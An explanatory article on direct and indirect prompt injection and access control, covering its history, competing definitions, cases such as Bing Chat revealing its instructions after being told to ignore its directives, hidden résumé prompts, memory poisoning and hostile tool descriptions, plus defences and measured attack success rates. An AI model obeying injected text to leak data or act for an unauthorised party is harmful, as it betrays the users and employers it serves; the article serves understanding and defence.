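# Direct and indirect prompt injection and weak access control in AI applications

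## What are prompt injection and access control?

Prompt injection is text that causes a language model to follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build applications on these models, such as translators, customer-service chatbots and assistants that handle office email. An attacker can type the injected text into the application (direct prompt injection) or plant it in an email, web page or file that the application later reads (indirect prompt injection).

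Access control, a much older subject than prompt injection, covers the rules and checks that decide who or what may read or change which resource, such as which employees can open the payroll folder or which programs can write to the customer database. The two subjects overlap because developers now connect language models to mailboxes, file stores and payment systems. An injected instruction might spoil a translation in a translation program, but it can expose all of someone's correspondence in a program that can read and send their mail. The size of the loss depends largely on what the program had permission to do.

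### An office assistant and its four parties

An office assistant might read an employee's mail and shared files and send mail for the employee. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of blog posts, the programmer Simon Willison calls this kind of personal assistant his favourite hypothetical target, because it has access to private data, can take actions and regularly reads text from strangers. Four parties have a stake in such an assistant.

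| Party | Part in the example | Entitled to | Not entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the assistant, writes its standing instructions, chooses its tools | Set what the assistant does and declines to do | Browse the employer's mail and files at will |
| Employer | Buys the assistant and owns the business data | Decide which data and functions the assistant may reach, and for which staff | Reach the data of the developer's other customers |
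| Employee | Gives the assistant its daily tasks | Read their own mail and the files open to them; send mail in their own name | Open files the employer restricts, such as payroll |
| Outside sender | Writes to the employee | Put a message in the employee's inbox | Read anything in the mailbox, or direct the assistant |

Anyone who knows the employee's address can legitimately send text that the assistant reads, but an outside sender has no right to decide what the assistant does next.

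### What the model receives

The model works from an input that the application's software assembles for each request, and has no direct access to the mailbox. The developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, describe the job, its limits and how to use the available tools. The user message contains the employee's request, such as to summarise the morning's mail. The software may also add documents it has looked up, and it adds the result of any tool the model uses. The body of a stranger's email can therefore appear a few lines below the developer's instructions.

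Looking up documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question, then sends the question and the passages to the model together. Willison recounts a harmless accident with this method. Someone built a demonstration chatbot on the manual of one of his software projects, asked it about the meaning of life, and got an answer in the voice of a witty gerbil. The manual didn't address the question, but the search always returned the closest match it could find, which in this case was a sample prompt about playing a gerbil. The model followed that prompt as an instruction, even though it was only an example in a reference document.

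Software labels the parts of the input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for those from the application's builder, user for those from the end user, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for whatever a program returned. (Elsewhere, "system prompt" commonly means the developer's text.) The application, not the model, sets the role. Software then converts the messages and their roles into tokens, which are small units such as a word or a piece of a word, before they reach the model.

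The roles matter because OpenAI ranks them. Its fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and finally defaults that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should treat instructions inside them as information unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this chain of command as the way to settle conflicts between instructions from different sources. In the office assistant example, the developer outranks the employee, and the outside sender's email has no authority. OpenAI tries to train its models to behave this way, but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

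### How text becomes action

If a model on its own writes "send this file to the accountant", nothing is sent. To let the model act, the developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the format of the inputs it needs. The model can then output a tool call, which is a request that surrounding software carries out. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

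For the employee's request about the morning's mail, the steps run roughly as follows.

1. The application sends the model the system prompt, the tool list and the request.
2. The model returns a structured call naming the mail-search tool and the dates to search.
3. The application's code runs the search against the mail system.
4. The code appends the results to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
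5. The model either returns another call, which sends the process back to the third step, or writes the summary.

A language model connected to tools in this way is an AI agent. The loop can repeat many times for a single request, and each round may bring in text that neither the developer nor the employee has seen. In the third step, ordinary software sits between the model's output and the mailbox, and it can refuse a call, narrow it, or hold it until the employee approves.

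Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers instead of relying on the application's code. It passes the result to the model, usually before the application receives anything. The developer enables the tool and sees the outcome afterwards, so there is less opportunity to inspect each step.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, which Anthropic released in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It saves developers from writing a separate connector for every combination of application and service. An MCP server is a program that lists the tools and data it offers and carries out requests for them. The AI application contains an MCP client, which fetches the list, makes the tools available to the model and passes the model's calls to the server. The office assistant might use one server for the mail system and another for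 the shared files. The common format makes it easy to add a third, perhaps one that a stranger wrote. The format does not determine how much access is appropriate. The mail system still requires proof of permission, and whoever sets up the connection chooses what that permission covers.

### Permissions in plain words

Computer systems control access in two steps. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. An employee who logs in with a password and a code from a phone has been authenticated, but the file store may still block them from opening the payroll folder because they are not authorised to do so.

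A credential is whatever serves as proof in the first step, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a certificate. Programs mostly use access tokens, which are strings of characters that a login system issues after someone has authenticated. (These are unrelated to the tokens that make up a model's input.) An access token usually carries scopes, which state what its holder may do. One scope might allow reading mail and another sending it. The consent screens that appear when someone connects a new app to a Google or Microsoft account list these scopes in everyday language. Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or an administrator cancels it.

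Software can also have its own account, called a service account, which lets it run at night or serve many people without anyone logging in. The developer of the office assistant could give it a service account that can read every mailbox in the company, and rely on the assistant's code to show each employee only the right one. The alternative is delegated access, in which the assistant acts with only the permissions of the employee it is serving. Both designs produce the same summary of the morning's mail, but if something goes wrong, the service account could expose every mailbox in the company rather than only what that employee can access.

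Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that only summarises mail needs permission to read mail but not to send it. Employees change jobs and trial projects end, but the access tokens issued for them continue to work. Access management is the work of issuing identities, credentials and permissions, reviewing them, and withdrawing them when they are no longer needed.

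OpenAI asks its models to work within an agreed scope, with no more access than necessary, and compares this approach to least privilege. However, a model that has learned to give tool results no authority will only usually behave accordingly, while a token without permission to send mail cannot send it, whatever text the model has read. But a valid token doesn't show the mail system whose text prompted the request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority in this way on behalf of someone who lacks it.

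### How the problem got its name

The first known report of prompt injection went to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, had found that text in the material given to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could override the model's task. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) presents the first email, which concerned classification tasks, and records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble called the weakness command injection and kept it private, following the custom of giving developers time to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

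The name "prompt injection" appeared ten days later, apparently independently. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services that wrap GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, "a prompt-injection attack". The problem drew wider attention only in September. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he instructed GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks.

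The next day Willison, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), named the problem and argued that it was a security flaw. He compared it to SQL injection, an attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then change the command. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

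Within days the public was trying prompt injection on a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on 15 September. The bot used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its instructions and produce absurd threats. Cefalu cited such use when he made his own report public later that month, in a comment under *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. He described himself there as the first to discover the issue. The dated email supports an early report, though somebody else may already have noticed the weakness and said nothing. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also places Cefalu's report in May and the public release, through Goodside, in September. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with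 coining the phrase "prompt injection" four months before he did.

According to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI*, prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022 because the models were so constrained and had no connection to outside systems. Tool calls and broad permissions have since removed that protection.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent, whether or not any application is under attack. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison objected to this in March 2024, arguing that prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from another source. Someone who coaxes a model with no application around it into giving a recipe for napalm has jailbroken it. This isn't prompt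 injection, because there is no developer's instruction to subvert and the user wanted the output.

Suppose an outside sender's email gets the office assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Forwarding sales figures is ordinary office work, so safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse it, and the assistant would have been right to comply if the employee had asked. The request is an attack because it came from someone without the authority to make it, which may not be clear from its wording. Willison therefore warned that a company that buys a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may get a product that blocks the napalm request but still allows the sales figures to be forwarded.

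Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that two widely used references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar, which sells AI security products, grants that the grouping makes some sense, since both attacks steer a model through crafted input, but thinks it hides differences that matter when a company chooses its defences. On Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, one writer describes misunderstanding the distinction until a public discussion that included Goodside and Willison.

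Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice. Some chat products put part of their safety rules in the system prompt, as Willison found with the image generator in ChatGPT, so a user who overrides that prompt is performing an injection and also getting round a safety rule. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat defences against injection, particularly defences that use a second model to look for attacks.

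## How do direct and indirect prompt injection differ?

An employee can give the office assistant a hostile instruction directly, or an outside sender can deliver the same instruction indirectly in an email. The model may respond to both in the same way, but the two attackers start with different access, and their attacks can harm different people.

Early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone else supplies the prompt, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and on code-completion tools and their own test applications.

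| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The person using the application | Someone else, who may not even have an account |
| How it arrives | In the user's own message | In an email, web page, file or other content that the application reads |
| Whose authority the attacker borrows | That of the developer or the business running the application | Usually the user's, plus any wider access the application has |
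| Who is harmed | Usually the developer or the business, sometimes its other customers | Often the user or the user's employer |
| Who can notice | The business, which can log the message and the account that sent it | Perhaps nobody at the time, since the user may never see the text |

An employee gains nothing by tricking the assistant into reading the employee's own mail, which they already have the right to read. They gain only if the assistant can do something they can't, such as open the payroll folder through a service account. The outside sender starts with no rights in the mailbox, so they gain from borrowing even the employee's ordinary permissions.

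In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that a third party carries out an indirect injection, often against the application's primary user. That user may have little chance of spotting it. Bing Chat could read the page on screen from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected the model even when a human reader couldn't see them. Attackers don't always need to hide the text, because few people read the whole of a long document that they have just asked an assistant to summarise.

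### Bing Chat, résumés and peer review

In February 2023, a Stanford student told Bing Chat to ignore its earlier directives, and it disclosed its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. Another student confirmed the result by posing as an OpenAI developer. Microsoft acknowledged the issue and said that its controls were still evolving. This was direct prompt injection because the students typed the text themselves into the ordinary chat box. The loss fell on Microsoft, whose instructions they had exposed.

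Some job applicants use indirect prompt injection by adding instructions to their résumés, in white text on a white background, for any AI screening tool to rate them highly. The recruiter does not see the instructions, but the tool reads them. Newspapers had reported the practice by October 2025. Earlier that year, researchers had found hidden prompts in academic papers, intended to get a favourable verdict from any AI system used in peer review.

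The harm in these examples comes from people relying on the screening tool's output. A recruiter may interview the wrong person and miss a better applicant. Nobody steals data, and the tool needs no permission beyond reading the file. Greshake and colleagues had warned of this sort of harm in 2023, describing the model as an easily manipulated layer between people and the information they want.

An applicant may upload the résumé through the employer's website and so be a user of that website, but they still count as an outsider because the screening tool serves the recruiter. The test is therefore whether the attacker was the person the model was serving, not just whether they used the system in some way.

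### The published definitions

Security organisations broadly agree on cases like these, but their definitions differ in wording and sometimes in meaning. The non-profit OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its list of top risks for language-model applications on 3 August. Prompt injection, listed as LLM01, kept first place. Respan (2026), which sells testing for AI agents, summarises the entry.

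MITRE's ATLAS catalogue divides prompt injection into three types. Its general entry, *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers malicious prompts that an adversary crafts to make a model act in unintended ways. Under it, *Direct* covers an adversary who acts as a user, *Indirect* covers one who goes through a separate data channel, such as a website or database, and *Triggered* covers injections that a user's action or some other event sets off. Google gave its own short definitions in an April 2026 post about injections on the public web.

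| Source | Direct | Indirect | Place of jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | A malicious user prompts the model | An attacker gets prompts to the model without direct access, typically in data it is likely to retrieve | Prompt injection includes getting round content restrictions |
| OWASP, as Respan reports it | A user, or someone with the user's access path, supplies the input | The model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw | A subset of direct injection |
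| NIST | The main user adds instructions to higher-trust ones, such as the system prompt | A third party alters a resource that the model reads while running | A "direct prompting attack", the wider class that also contains direct injection |
| MITRE | An adversary injects prompts as a user of the model | An adversary injects prompts through a separate data channel | Direct injection includes generating harmful content |
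| Google | A user jailbreaks a chatbot | An AI system processes content containing malicious instructions | The same as direct injection |

The table omits Willison because his test for prompt injection is whether trusted and untrusted text are mixed, regardless of whether the untrusted text came from the user or a stranger. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of each. In one, the user of a translation program types a request for a pirate poem and gets the poem instead of a translation. In the other, a stranger emails an assistant and asks it to forward private messages. Willison considers both prompt injection, but sees no real damage in the pirate poem.

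NIST's view of direct prompt injection is close to Willison's. It uses the term only for cases where the user's instructions are combined with others that deserve more trust, and uses "direct prompting attack" for anything a hostile user might try.

Google's phrase about jailbreaking therefore describes only some direct injections. The student who exposed Bing Chat's instructions used a direct injection but wasn't asking for dangerous material. NIST lists extracting a system prompt as an invasion of privacy and puts jailbreaks under a different goal, enabling misuse. OWASP's broad definition includes jailbreaking but also allows for other kinds of direct injection. Google's post was about the indirect form and mentioned the direct one only in passing, so Google may not have intended a strict definition. But someone who read the phrase as one would overlook attacks like that of the employee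 who persuades an assistant to open the payroll folder.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that the same confusion leads developers to ignore the risk to their own applications. They assume that prompt injection means getting a chatbot to say something embarrassing, and decide that this is the model vendor's problem. Willison accepts some of the blame for the name. He expected people to recognise the reference to SQL injection, but those who didn't know that attack guessed that the term meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

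Definitions also disagree on whether prompt injection requires an attacker. According to Respan and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's definition doesn't require one. It covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend, including input from a legitimate user. The software manual that accidentally produced a witty gerbil would therefore count under OWASP's definition, but not under MITRE's entry, which begins with an adversary and a malicious prompt.

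Google's definition of prompt injection refers to malicious instructions, but its examples include requests it calls benign, such as website owners asking AI summarisers to add helpful context. Anyone counting injections has to decide first whether to include these requests, because they would make the count larger than the number of attacks.

The definitions also differ in whether they separate direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is or by where the instructions appear. NIST considers whether the attacker is the primary user, and whether the attacker can send the model messages or change the documents and pages it will read. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in guidance for the public, distinguishes instructions that an attacker types into the chat field from instructions hidden in content the model is asked to read. The two tests agree on the Bing Chat and résumé examples.

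### Cases that fit badly

Four situations are harder to classify. Under Willison's test, all four are prompt injection if the untrusted text ends up beside trusted instructions, and no further classification is needed. The other definitions do require further classification, but few were written with all four situations in mind, so some of the answers below depend on how broadly one reads the wording.

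Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website inserts an instruction into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT without checking it. They call this a "user-driven" injection and count it as a way of delivering an indirect injection, even though the text arrives in the user's own message.

NIST's test, which is based on who carries out the attack, gives the same result, since a third party mounted the attack and the user is its victim. MITRE's direct entry doesn't fit because the adversary isn't the user, and its indirect entry fits poorly because there was no separate data channel. OWASP's wording, as Respan summarizes it, supports either label, because the user supplied the input but didn't write it and may not have seen the offending line. A peer reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot is in much the same position as the visitor who pastes text.

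A user may also attack through a document, by putting instructions in their own file because the application filters only typed messages. In both situations, the attacker's identity seems the better guide to who is at fault and who needs protecting, while the place where the text entered shows which filter could have caught it.

**An assistant saves the instruction in its memory.** Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document could alter the long-term memory of Gemini, Google's assistant. Google rated the risk as low, because the attack required the user's involvement and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes.

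The saved note may be the only part of the original document that reaches a later conversation. The user never typed the note, and the attacker never sent it to that conversation. Greshake and colleagues treat this as a continuation of the original injection. NIST's definition covers it if the memory counts as a resource that the third party has altered. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry lists persistent memory as one of the routes for prompt injection.

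MITRE's triggered category fits most closely, since it covers text that sits in the victim's environment until an event activates it. However, "triggered" describes when an injection takes effect, while the other two categories describe how it got in, so one planted note can be both triggered and indirect.

**A tool's description contains the instruction.** An application can put the tool descriptions from an MCP server in the model's input before the user has asked for anything. If a stranger wrote the server, they also wrote that part of the input. On most readings this isn't direct injection, because the user didn't type the instruction. But it also differs from the situation that Greshake and colleagues mainly had in mind, more than a year before MCP existed, in which the application looks up the text in answer to a request. Their closest example is an instruction in code that a programmer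 imports from a public repository.

MITRE's "separate data channel" and NIST's idea of controlling a resource could both be read broadly enough to include a tool description. NIST also places third-party plugins in the software supply chain, the outside components a program depends on. OWASP has a separate Supply Chain entry, which Respan describes as covering where a tool came from. The supply-chain label may be more useful for a tool description, because a company can decline to install a stranger's server, while it can't stop strangers from sending email.

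Sources can disagree about whether an injection is direct or indirect when another agent sends the message. Suppose a supplier's scheduling agent writes to the office assistant to arrange a delivery, and the supplier has put a hostile instruction in the message. If the assistant treats that agent's requests much like the employee's, the supplier is acting as a user, and the injection fits MITRE's entry for direct injection. It also fits OWASP's if the agent has what Respan calls the user's access path. By NIST's test, however, the injection is indirect, because the assistant works for the employee and the supplier is a third party.

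The supplier may also be innocent, since its agent could have read a web page containing a planted instruction and passed it along. Greshake and colleagues foresaw a similar risk in email programs that can read and send messages, where an injected prompt might spread from user to user like a computer worm. The person who planted the text may then be several steps away from the assistant that acts on it.

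OWASP deals with this partly by publishing two lists. Respan explains that the list for language-model applications covers the model as a component, while the other covers agents that use tools and carry memory between sessions. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises people to read both.

### Where the distinction helps and where it stops

The distinction mainly helps developers decide whom to distrust. A business can guard against hostile users by monitoring their accounts, banning them, or verifying people's identities before granting access, all of which NIST lists among its measures against direct attacks. These measures don't stop an outside sender who has no account. Checking what users type can also miss an outsider's attack. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues noted that some systems filtered their input but didn't apply the filter to retrieved content.

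Developers also need to examine different permissions for each type of injection. For direct injection, they need to check what the application can do that the user isn't allowed to do. Delegated access closes that gap, but it does much less against indirect injection, where the attacker wants to use the employee's own permissions. For indirect injection, developers need to check what the assistant can access on the employee's behalf and what it can send or change after reading a stranger's text.

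Whether an injection is direct or indirect doesn't determine how serious it is. Direct injection can do more harm than the examples of the pirate poem and Bing Chat's codename suggest. NIST warns that a user can manipulate an agent's tool calls and potentially compromise the systems behind it. Indirect injections can be trivial, and Google found web pages whose hidden text merely told AI readers to change their tone.

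The labels "direct" and "indirect" become less useful as an agent takes more steps between receiving a request and acting on it. They describe how text entered the system, but the agent may since have summarised that text, saved it or passed it to another agent. Unless the software recorded where each part of the model's input came from, a developer who inspects the input later may be unable to tell which label applies.

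## Why do models follow instructions from the wrong source, and how often?

While it is working, a model has much the same difficulty as that developer. The office assistant's model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Every earlier token can affect the result, regardless of who wrote it.

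The role labels become special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, and well-built software stops outsiders from inserting real ones. But the model receives these markers as tokens in the same sequence as the text. During training, it sees many examples in which a good answer obeys the text after one marker and treats the text after another as material to work on, and it learns to do the same most of the time. No part of the model checks a label and prevents the text under it from affecting the output.

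Such a check would be hard to design, because the assistant has to use an email's content to summarize it. It also needs to understand any instructions in the email, so that it can report, for example, that a supplier wants an invoice paid by Friday. And if the employee asks it to work through a to-do list in a shared file, it should follow the instructions in that file. Whether the assistant should act on a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the employee has asked for, and neither may be clear from the sentence alone.

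### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

The reliable defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. A program that looks up customers by name sends the database a command with a blank where the name will go. The database works out the structure of the command before it takes the visitor's text as the value for the blank. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the text can't change the command, so the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none.

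David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the centre, that language models have no equivalent of this step. David C had noticed that security professionals with web application experience often assumed prompt injection and SQL injection were alike. They are alike up to a point, since several classic security flaws arise when a system treats data as instructions, and a screening tool obeying a hidden line in a résumé looks like another example.

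In the classic cases, however, the computer processes instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. Some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers therefore have no built-in difference to enforce, and it is "very possible" that they will never fully eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

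David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. With a language model, they can only make confusion less likely and limit its consequences. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for an application, a language model may be the wrong tool.

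The history of SQL injection isn't reassuring either. The attack is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches, even though the flaw had a known and complete remedy.

This argument shows that current models offer no guarantee, but not how often they fail, since a model could respect a boundary almost every time without anything enforcing it.

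### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat the model, *g*, as a function with two inputs, the instructions *s* and the data *d*. They then take an extra instruction *x*, called a probe, and compare what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is among the instructions:

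separation(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *d* + *x*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

The plus sign means the probe has been added to that input. *D* measures how much the model's likely outputs differ between the two arrangements, and the average covers many combinations of instructions, data and probes. If the model carries out the probe wherever it appears, the outputs are similar and the score is close to zero. A high score means the probe's position makes a large difference.

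Nobody can list every output a model might produce, so the researchers use a simpler test. They give each probe a "witness", a word that should appear in the answer only if the model has carried out the probe. For example, a probe might ask the colour of a clear sky, with "blue" as its witness. The practical score is the share of probes that the model does not carry out when they are in the data, counting only those that it does carry out when they are among the instructions.

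Suppose a model carries out 90 of 100 probes when they are given as instructions, and 60 of those 90 when they are in the data. It ignores the other 30 in the data, so its separation score is 30/90, or about 33%. The researchers report the 90% separately as a measure of usefulness, because a model that ignored most instructions could still get a good separation score.

None of the models in the study separated instructions from data well. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either helped little or made the model less useful. Those models are now old, but the method has a lasting advantage over counting successful attacks. Its probes are harmless, so a model can't score well just by refusing dangerous requests. Each probe is wrong only because of where it comes from, like the stranger's request that the office assistant forward the sales figures.

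### Training models to rank their sources

OpenAI's ranking of system, developer and user messages began as a training method. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* and tested it on GPT-3.5. They generated two kinds of training examples. In one, they split a request into compatible parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to follow them all. In the other, they put a conflicting instruction at a low level and trained the model to answer as though it had never seen that instruction.

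The trained model became much better at resisting attacks, including some types absent from its training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests. Every defence of this kind has this trade-off, because a model that ignores anything resembling an instruction in a document will also ignore the employee's to-do list.

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models, to find the training examples. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red whenever it found a prompt that made a defending model violate higher-priority instructions, then used the successful attacks to train GPT-5.6. One attack technique succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

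Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it. Google said in June 2025 that it had "significantly enhanced" the defences of its Gemini 2.5 models against indirect injection. It still added other layers around the model, including software that looks for injections in content and prompts that require users to confirm some actions.

Another approach is to make the boundary easier for the model to recognise. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking outside content made injection harder, and even enclosing the content in labelled tags can help. For example, the application might insert an unusual character between all the words of an email so that every part of the text shows where it came from. The model can more easily lose track of a label at the top of a long email.

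*ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) marks data inside the model. A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The word "forward" normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so the two versions of "forward" differ from the start. Models with this design scored higher on separating instructions from data without becoming less useful.

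A model with rotated embeddings still has to learn what the rotation means, and the application has to identify the data correctly. David C's objection applies to all these methods, because they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently have one. ASIDE comes closest to changing the technology, but it makes the distinction visible to the model without enforcing it.

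### Test results for direct injection

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how it performed before release. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Some companies instead report the share that the model resists.

In August 2026 OpenAI added results for GPT-Red's attacks to its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to TechRepublic, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol, or one in 2,000. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the next model resisted 99.99% of attacks, so about one in 10,000 succeeded. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one.

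These percentages come from attacks in OpenAI's own test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in a real product. TechRepublic also describes GPT-Red's attacks on Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in one of OpenAI's offices. The attacks led Vendy to cancel another customer's order, cut its prices and offer a product worth over $100 for 50 cents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, using both direct and indirect injection, against 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attempts, a little over 3%, made an agent break its rules. Most of the agents broke a rule within 10 to 100 attempts in most of the scenarios.

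### Test results for indirect injection

Indirect attacks succeed more often in OpenAI's tests. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna is smaller than Sol, so the more capable model wasn't more resistant here. The rate fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, about one-eighteenth of Sol's.

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test its models with 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions in 2026. The attacks hid instructions in content that an agent would read while writing code, using tools or operating a computer. The instructions were meant to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which had its additional safeguards switched on.

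In a third test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board full of posts that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI designed the test to study unwanted contact between agents, but following such a post would also count as indirect prompt injection. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

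OpenAI's tests give three very different figures for Sol: 3.77%, 27.0% and 52%. How often indirect injection succeeds against the model depends on the attacks, the task and the number of attempts, so none of the three is a general rate.

Anthropic's results vary just as much for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures that the technology news site VentureBeat took from the company's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

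A model that scores zero may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate were 1.5%, it would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 200 independent attempts. The coding result is consistent with a very low failure rate, but 200 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200.

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, gives attack success rates on coding of 0.41% for that model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. These rates are higher than the zero for Opus 4.6, more likely because the attacks had improved than because the newer models were worse, since this test used attacks that adapted to the model. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

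| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | About 0.05% |
| OpenAI, direct | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, indirect | GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, indirect | GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
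| Anthropic, coding agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Anthropic, graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | 78.6% |

Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so none of these rows describes either company's latest models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition that tested only indirect injection. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. Every model failed some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply to the user also gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

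Governments have tested for the same weakness, which they call "agent hijacking". In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the leading American models it tested.

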